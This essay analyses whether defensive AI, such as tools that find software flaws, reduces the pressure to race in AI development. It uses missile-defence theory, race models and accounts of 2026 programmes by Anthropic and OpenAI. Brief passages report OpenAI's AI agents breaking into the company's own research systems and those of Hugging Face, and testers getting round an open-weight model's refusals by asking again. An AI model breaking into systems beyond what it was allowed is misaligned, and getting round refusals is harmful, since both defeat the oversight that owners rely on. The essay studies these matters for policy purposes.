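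Missile defences for the United States can affect its allies even if their own defences stay the same. By Roberts's reasoning, they should make American promises to protect allies more believable. But if China responds with several hundred more warheads that can reach American cities, and most would get through, keeping those promises becomes riskier. Suppose an ally's defences prevent 30% of the loss and it believes that America's promise cuts the chance of attack by a fifth. An arsenal is then worth 2.8 units to the ally, just below its cost. If the ally stops believing the promise, the value rises to 3.5, above the cost. Patriots in Japan carry much less of this risk than interceptors in Alaska or in orbit, because they give China no reason to build more intercontinental missiles.

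## In theory, would defensive AI reduce the pressure to race?

In theory, defensive AI could reduce the pressure to race, but mainly the pressure that comes from fear of what a rival might do with a stronger system. Defensive AI means AI that protects against attack, for example by finding and repairing software flaws, without adding to the power to attack. Race pressure is the incentive to develop more powerful AI faster and less carefully because a rival might get there first.

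The argument closely resembles the substitution argument for missile defence. A state or company that can withstand what a rival's stronger AI might do to it loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to take risks to come first. In theory, a well-defended country would develop AI more slowly and carefully, but it would still develop it, whereas a well-defended ally might do without nuclear weapons.

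### Why states and companies race

Of the motives for racing to build AI, fear of domination is the most like the fear of nuclear attack. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes and rejects the usual case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. According to that case, whoever controls AGI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take control over everyone else, so no state could safely let a hostile one win. The paper notes that without such an advantage, defeat would lose "much of its anticipated horror", because other countries could resist the winner and might catch up. Good defences would be one way to deny the winner that advantage.

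States may also race for what they hope to gain. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wants democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A government with that aim might slow down if its rivals' networks became safer, since it would then gain less by winning, but making its own networks safer would not slow it down. Defences that every state had would therefore reduce both the fear of being dominated and the reward for dominating others. They would not affect the hope of faster economic growth or new medicines.

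Commercial competition is even harder for defences to reduce. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls as its rival's improves. Safety research advances at a steady rate in the background, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of it. Faster safety research makes it easier for the firms to hold back together, but they may still race even if it advances almost as fast as they can. Defensive AI would change little in this model, because a firm protected from hacking would still lose customers to a rival with a better product.

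*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, competition with rivals, and the harm a disaster would do to people outside the firm. Defences would not make a firm more patient, and a firm that ignores the harm it might do to others has no more reason to be careful when they are better protected.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which teams trade safety for speed. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

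In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster. They suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. They do not discuss defences, but defensive AI would also lower e, because a protected team has less to fear from the winner.

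Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the cut gains it εse/µ. But if the team was going to win anyway, the cut makes a disaster more likely, at an average cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

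s = µ / (en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams and µ = 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises s from 0.5 to 1, so the risk of disaster falls from 50% to zero.

The model also covers teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. The table shows the risk of disaster in each case, calculated from the model's formulas with µ = 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
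|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Halving enmity reduces the risk in every case, but often not by much. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI research resembled the top row, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies now publish test scores and sell access to their models, so the bottom row may be more realistic.

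Halving enmity through defences would also be hard, because e includes every reason a team has to mind losing, not only the harm it fears. Suppose e is 1, with 0.7 coming from fear and 0.3 from missed gains. Defences that remove half the feared harm then lower e to 0.65. With two teams, the risk falls to 23% if they know nobody's capability and 51% if they know everyone's. If only 0.2 comes from fear, the same defences lower e to 0.9, and the risks are 44% and 63%. Nobody has measured how much of the enmity between real AI developers is fear.

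The model gives every team the same enmity, but defences might protect only one. Suppose neither of two teams knows its own or the other's capability, and the protected team has an enmity of 0.5 while the other has an enmity of 1. The same method then gives a risk of about 28%. The unprotected team also becomes more careful, because a slower rival is easier to beat. The protected team wins only about 40% of the time.

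The model is less encouraging if defences also limit the damage from an AI disaster. Suppose each team now values a disaster at 0.5 instead of 0, and its enmity has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The risk depends on the ratio of enmity to the loss from a disaster, which is the same as before, so the risk returns to 50%. A disaster would do less harm but would be just as likely. Similarly, in Powell's model of nuclear crises, a better-protected state accepts more risk.

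### Fear and temptation

Even if defences removed the fear of losing, a developer might still cut corners to beat a careful rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game that separates these two motives. Two developers each choose to be always safe or always unsafe. If both are safe, each gets 59 points. If only one is safe, it gets 5.4 points, while the unsafe one gets 121.6 if it avoids disaster. If both are unsafe, each gets 68 if they avoid disaster.

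Let p be the risk of disaster for an unsafe developer. If both developers are unsafe, neither wants to switch to being safe as long as 68 × (1 − p) is at least 5.4, which holds for risks up to 92%. If both are safe, neither wants to switch to being unsafe as long as 59 is at least 121.6 × (1 − p), which holds only for risks of 52% or more.

Suppose defensive AI raises the safe loser's payoff from 5.4 to 30. Two unsafe developers would then have reason to stop once the risk passed 56%, instead of 92%. That is a large improvement, but the 52% threshold stays the same, because it depends on the temptation to beat a careful rival. Below 52%, both developers would still choose to be unsafe.

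### The case for building defences first

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes speeding up protective technologies more than those that can harm people (Buterin, 2025). The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. The last term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later co-wrote the race model. In 2002 he called for "differential technological development", which means trying to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they guard against.

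Buterin argues that where attack is easy, someone can pose as everybody's protector and stay in power permanently. He wants tools that protect people from more than just hackers, whoever is in charge. In his example, a dangerous virus appears in 2042, but air filters, pocket virus detectors and masks stop it within two months, with little need for central control. If such tools existed, it would matter less who built the strongest AI.

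Buterin is a leading advocate of defence, but he finds one objection to relying on it alone especially persuasive. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) another three, there is no time to build all these defences, so governments must also slow the dangerous work. He would start with legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

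*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives a reason to think defence might eventually win. In its models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. A simplified example shows how this could happen with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, both sides search for them independently and equally well, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds at once. The attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed. If each side finds a share q of the flaws, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − (1 − q(1 − q))^10, which rises until q reaches one half and then falls.

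| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

If AI makes both sides much better at searching, it could take them past the dangerous middle of the table, but they would have to go through it first. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* reaches a related conclusion using a model of war, in which states are best off when defence has a large advantage and worst off when the balance is intermediate. At an intermediate balance, states need large forces to deter attack and fight bigger wars when deterrence fails. Defences that only made the contest more even could therefore leave states worse off.

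A different approach would limit what the leading state can do. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a secure processor to AI chips that could prove to outsiders how the chips had been used, or block uses that broke agreed rules. A leading state could then offer "sovereignty guarantees", such as a promise not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. Its rivals would have less to fear even if their own defences were poor.

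Aarne and Petrie see serious limits to this. A treaty can name known threats to nuclear deterrence, such as advanced missile defence, but it can't list weapons that AI has yet to invent. Inspectors would have to monitor a country's entire research system to check for those. By the time the new weapons appeared, the weaker state might also have lost the economic and military strength to object. It may therefore prefer to bargain early for a limit on the leader's advantage, but the leader has more reason to refuse such a limit.

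### Why the protection might not hold

The best defensive AI may be the most advanced model. In the example with ten flaws, suppose a rival's newest model finds 99% of them while the defender's older one finds 90%. The attacker's chance of success is then about 65%, compared with 9% if both used the newest model. A country that wants to defend itself would therefore have a reason to race. It could avoid racing if the leader let it use the stronger model to fix its flaws, but it would then depend on the leader much as an ally depends on its patron for interceptors.

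Finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders, because an attacker can use a list of flaws until the owners fix them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI often favours attack for this reason. A web browser gets frequent updates, but power and water systems may go years without fixes because they cannot stop running or because the company that wrote the software has closed. If owners leave one in ten of the discovered flaws unfixed, the 9% in the last row of the table rises to 68%. The delay is worse in biology, where a cure usually takes longer to develop than a new disease takes to spread.

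Hendrycks and his co-authors would share technology widely if it favours defence and restrict it if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. A system that finds software flaws may favour either, depending on how quickly its users can fix them. Giving it to every ally could protect a country that updates its software promptly and endanger one that does not.

Protection also becomes outdated as rivals improve their models. How quickly this happens depends on how far apart the models are. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a single step forward would let one state dominate the rest. On a hypothetical scale of capability, a system at level 30 might overwhelm a country with AI at level 15, but not one at level 29. Followers can also stay close by copying or stealing the leader's model. An interview with Buterin published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes the worst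 case, in which a sudden leap lets one developer find all the later improvements before anyone else. Defences built for the old models might then fail all at once.

If the leader uses AI to protect its model, followers can no longer count on stealing it. The leader's advantage may then last longer, which would give followers more reason to fear losing. Defensive AI could therefore raise enmity when it protects the leader's laboratory, even though it could lower enmity by protecting the followers' power stations.

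Defences also might not restrain the most reckless developer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors decides the outcome for all. Four developers might slow down because they felt safe, while a fifth went ahead for profit or glory.

The most dangerous defences would be those that could stop nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman point out that AI could give one state a decisive advantage over nuclear powers only if it prevented them from striking back. A rival that expected this might attack data centres and chip factories before the AI was ready, perhaps hoping to keep the war limited. Hendrycks and his co-authors count a near-perfect missile shield among the "superweapons" that AI might produce. Like the city defences that Jervis classed as offensive, such a shield would threaten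 other states even if its purpose were defensive, in a way that repairs to hospital software would not.

### Staying vulnerable on purpose

Hendrycks and colleagues think states can reduce the pressure to race by keeping their AI projects vulnerable to attack. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would first spy on the project, then secretly tamper with it, then attack it openly with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every state expected this, none would gain by racing. Defensive AI would instead reduce the pressure by making it less harmful to lose the race.

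"Superintelligence Strategy" compares MAIM with the ABM Treaty, under which the superpowers agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles, and suggests that states should agree not to fortify their data centres. They could still protect hospitals and power grids. But the paper also recommends that AI companies guard their models against theft by terrorists, and a laboratory that can keep out skilled thieves will also be harder for a foreign government to sabotage.

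Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see this as a serious weakness. A well-funded project might use its own AI to find and fix flaws until cyberattacks no longer worked. Its rivals could then stop it only with missiles, and might fire them at the wrong building because they were mistaken about what was inside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect MAIM to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge data centres. They still think it deserves study, since it could gain time, but they would rather have states agree on limits and verify that others comply.

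*The Manhattan Trap*, published in December 2024, starts from much the same premise as the later *Superintelligence Strategy*, that states will attack a project they think could dominate them. But it treats the danger of war as a reason not to start such a project. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing.

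With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance (11%) that the other will too. If defences gave a state that held back alone half a point instead of nothing, that threshold would fall to about 6%. Defences therefore make trust a little easier, but the main reason to hold back is still to avoid a race. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could be enough. This depends on both governments seeing the danger as Katzke and Futerman do. A government that thinks it would gain more by racing alone than by mutual restraint will race even if it trusts the other completely.

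### How defensive AI compares with missile defence

| | Missile defence | Defensive AI |
|---|---|---|
| What restraint gives up | A costly arsenal that may bring sanctions | Profits and scientific progress, as well as military power |
| Harm from one failure | A nuclear warhead can destroy a city | Victims can recover from most cyberattacks, but perhaps not from an engineered disease |
| Supply | Each interceptor works once, and several may cost more than the missile | Developers can copy a repair almost free, but owners must install it |
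| Testing | A few tests against imitation targets | Constant tests on real software, but none against AI that does not exist yet |
| Use for attack | A Patriot battery cannot bomb a city | A system that finds flaws can help its owner exploit them |
| How an adversary can respond | More missiles, decoys and lower flight paths | A stronger model, or an attack before owners install the repair |
| Dependence | On the patron that supplies interceptors | On whoever controls the best model |
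| Effect on nuclear retaliation | Homeland defences may weaken it; most regional ones do not | Software repairs do not weaken it; an AI-designed missile shield could |

Defensive AI's clearest advantage over interceptors is supply. The United States cannot send the same interceptor to both Seoul and Riyadh, but it can send both the same software patch and keep a copy for itself. Nor can an attacker use up a patch by firing cheap decoys, as it can with interceptors. Defensive AI is therefore easier to share, as long as the patron shares only the finished patches and keeps the system that finds the flaws.

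The benefits lost through restraint are a bigger problem for defensive AI than for missile defence. Under the decision rule for acquisition, a state will build nuclear weapons even if its defences are perfect, provided the weapons' benefits besides security exceed their cost. Few states are in that position, because nuclear weapons are expensive and earn no money. A leading AI company may well be, because it earns its income from the models it would have to delay.

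## What does experience with defensive AI in 2026 show so far?

In 2026 two AI companies gave selected defenders hacking tools unavailable to the public, and the defenders used them to find thousands of software flaws. We do not yet know whether this made any government or company less eager to build stronger AI. Anthropic, one of the two, even treats the danger of AI hacking as a reason for the United States to stay ahead. Cyber security is the only field where companies have handed out AI for defence on a large scale, so it offers the first practical test of the theory, though a short and narrow one.

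### Who got access

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model which it said was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company shared the model with defenders but withheld it from the public. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own products and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which it would charge $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and $125 per million it wrote.

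In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each first had to meet the company's security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, also received access. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how many of them are governments. Organisations had spent two months lobbying for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

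OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs a similar programme, Daybreak, with two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models with fewer restrictions, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained for hacking. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists the conditions, which include identity checks, monitoring and a legal declaration about how the user will use the model.

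OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into a working attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, carried out 95% of them, while the general model with Blue access carried out 2%. Most defenders start with Blue access, which helps with everyday work such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins.

In early August, OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, because safety tests showed that it had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it again reserved some capabilities for selected defenders.

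That month OpenAI also promised $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support for organisations such as water utilities, local governments and small banks. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) says the United States will come first and partner countries later, and reports that 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces already use Daybreak. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* points out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. Both companies therefore have a commercial interest in defenders depending on their models.

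Since August, Anthropic has also let business customers have their code scanned by Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. They receive only a list of flaws and suggested repairs, and cannot ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says this arrangement makes misuse much less likely.

### What the defenders found and repaired

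The models found flaws much faster than people could repair them. According to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity in the first month or so. Companies that controlled their own code could act quickly. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

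Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and they have struggled to keep up with reports of flaws. Some asked Anthropic to report them more slowly. The company keeps a public count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded it in May, and Anthropic (2026) last updated it in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
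| Open-source projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to them | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known repairs | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Flaws reported without a known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a known repair doubled, but the number without one tripled. Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day over this period, while maintainers repaired about three. At that rate of repair, the outstanding flaws would take almost four years to fix, even if Anthropic reported no more. By November, its models had also found almost 38,000 possible flaws, most of which nobody had yet checked.

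In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. Anthropic had already addressed the first point, noting that maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public and that many reports were only a few weeks old.

By November, that explanation applied to fewer of the reports. Even if every known fix had been for a flaw reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed the flaws in only 39% of those reports within five months.

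The figures may overstate the problem, partly because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic also sent about 3,200 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. Outside security firms checked 6,376 other findings and confirmed 94% of them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that the company removed duplicates in November, so the earlier totals may be too high. The figures may also understate the problem, because a repair counts as soon as the maintainers release it, even if few users have installed it.

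OpenAI has published less about repairs. Google fixed a serious flaw that GPT-5.6-Cyber found in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. OpenAI reported finding more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, but did not say how many had been fixed.

In the earlier example with ten flaws, a defender who failed to repair one in ten of the discovered flaws had a 68% chance of being open to attack. If the defender repaired only 12%, the share shown on Anthropic's dashboard, an attacker with an equally good model would be almost certain to find a way in. So far attackers have usually had worse models than defenders, and the value of these programmes depends on how long that lasts.

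### How long the defenders' lead lasts

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't monitor users or withdraw it. A reasonable estimate is therefore that the defenders' lead ends when open-weight models match today's restricted ones. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best restricted ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

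AISI tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, in two ways. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code, it did about as well as the best models of four months earlier. It also had to break into simulated networks by itself. The main one takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI gives this second result less weight because it has only a few such networks.

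The open-weight models were also cheaper. A long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with the Anthropic models used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. The open-weight models' safeguards did little to stop the testers, who asked again when DeepSeek's model refused a few tasks.

The table shows when the lead that Mythos Preview gave its first users would end on different assumptions.

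| Assumption | When the lead would end |
|---|---|
| Four to seven months after 7 April, as in AISI's 2026 tests | August to November 2026 |
| Six to ten months after 7 April, as through most of 2025 | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| Six to twelve months after 2 June, when Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models | December 2026 to June 2027 |

AISI warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large improvement. A later test suggests that matching it may take longer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest restricted models. Kimi K3 was still better than GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails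 frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Even the latest date in the table leaves little time to repair thousands of flaws at three a day. Organisations that joined in June also had eight weeks less than the first partners.

Defenders regain a lead whenever a company builds a stronger AI model and shares it with them first, so a defence that depends on being a few months ahead gives the company a reason to race to build the next one.

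### Defences that a government can switch off

On 12 June, ten days after Anthropic expanded its programme, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version for the general public, with safeguards against hacking. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

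According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic's older models kept working, and by 21 August the company was offering Mythos 5 to business customers.

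Foreign governments that hoped to rely on American AI for their defence could see that Washington could cut off the best models within hours. This gives them a reason to want models of their own, just as the withdrawal of American troops in 1971 gave South Korea a reason to want a bomb. Software repairs are more dependable than access to a model, because a country keeps those it has installed whatever Washington decides later, though it will still need access to newer models to deal with new flaws.

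A patron can also demand restraint by threatening to withdraw its support, as the United States did when it supplied arms to South Korea and Taiwan. Anthropic and OpenAI announced no such condition. They asked users to protect the models and use them lawfully, but did not ask anyone to give up building their own.

### Did anyone change their plans?

The strongest evidence that defensive AI reduces race pressure would be a government or company that received access to it and then slowed or dropped its own frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) because it felt safer. Anthropic and OpenAI describe no such case in their programme announcements. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the announcements are about software flaws and the companies had no particular reason to discuss their users' plans for AI.

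The American companies' publications do not show how the EU, Japan, India, the Gulf states and China reacted to the programmes, if they did. Government records would be more useful. Comparing each government's budgets and plans for national models before and after it gained or failed to gain access could show whether it slowed down or sped up that work. Officials would also have to explain their reasons, since a government may fund its own AI to create jobs or gain prestige.

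Among companies, Google, Microsoft and Amazon are worth watching because they develop AI models and were among the first to use Mythos Preview. But they also compete for customers, and safer software would not change that.

Chinese developers were probably left out, since Anthropic names China among the states behind cyberattacks and presents the programme as a matter of security for democracies. The dates do not support reading the narrowing gap in AISI's tests as a sign that these developers sped up in response. DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 came out within about three months of Anthropic's announcement in April, so their developers had probably begun work on them before it. AISI also measured the gap against American models released by February, before the programme existed.

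The June order could provide a better test, because it removed access suddenly and for reasons unrelated to how much any foreign government wanted its own AI. If losing defensive AI increases race pressure, we would expect countries that had been using Mythos 5 to have put more into national models afterwards than other countries did. The difference might be small, however, because Mythos 5 was very new and the order also showed every country that American supply was unreliable.

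In 2026, OpenAI delayed Astra and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because they feared what people might do with the models, not because anyone felt well defended. Holding back these releases did not necessarily slow the development of the next models.

Any effect on research plans would also take time to appear. Companies order chips and build data centres years ahead, so most of what they did in 2026 followed from decisions made before these programmes began.

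### Would better defence answer the reasons for racing?

In September 2026 the US government rejected calls to slow the development of frontier AI. Better defence could weaken the case for going fast only where that case rests on the danger from rivals. Anthropic had made this kind of case in April, when it introduced Mythos Preview and described the new hacking abilities as a further reason for America and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI.

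The theory predicts that defensive AI makes it less important to lead in AI, but Anthropic argues that defending against AI makes it more important. Both can be true at different times. While the world's software is full of flaws that a strong model can find, whoever has the strongest model can repair its own systems first and threaten everyone else's. A lead matters less once most of those flaws are gone.

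Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, makes a similar case for urgency in *The Defender's Window*. He wrote it after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. He acknowledges that OpenAI underestimated its models' hacking abilities. Since open-weight models are only a few months behind, he wants every organisation to start using AI immediately to find and repair its security flaws. The incident also shows that a company can create a new danger while developing the models it offers to defenders.

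If the reason for racing is to repair software before rivals catch up, faster repairs would serve as well as a longer lead. During a seven-month lead, maintainers working at the recent pace would fix about 690 of the flaws Anthropic reports. Doubling either the lead to 14 months or the pace of repair would raise that to about 1,380, but faster repair doesn't require a stronger model. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in August, is a step towards faster repair, though like OpenAI's $1 billion it consists of credits for the company's own models.

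Brockman expects AI to eventually favour defenders because it could write much safer code and prove mathematically that a program works as intended. If he is right, fear of being hacked should become a weaker reason to race.
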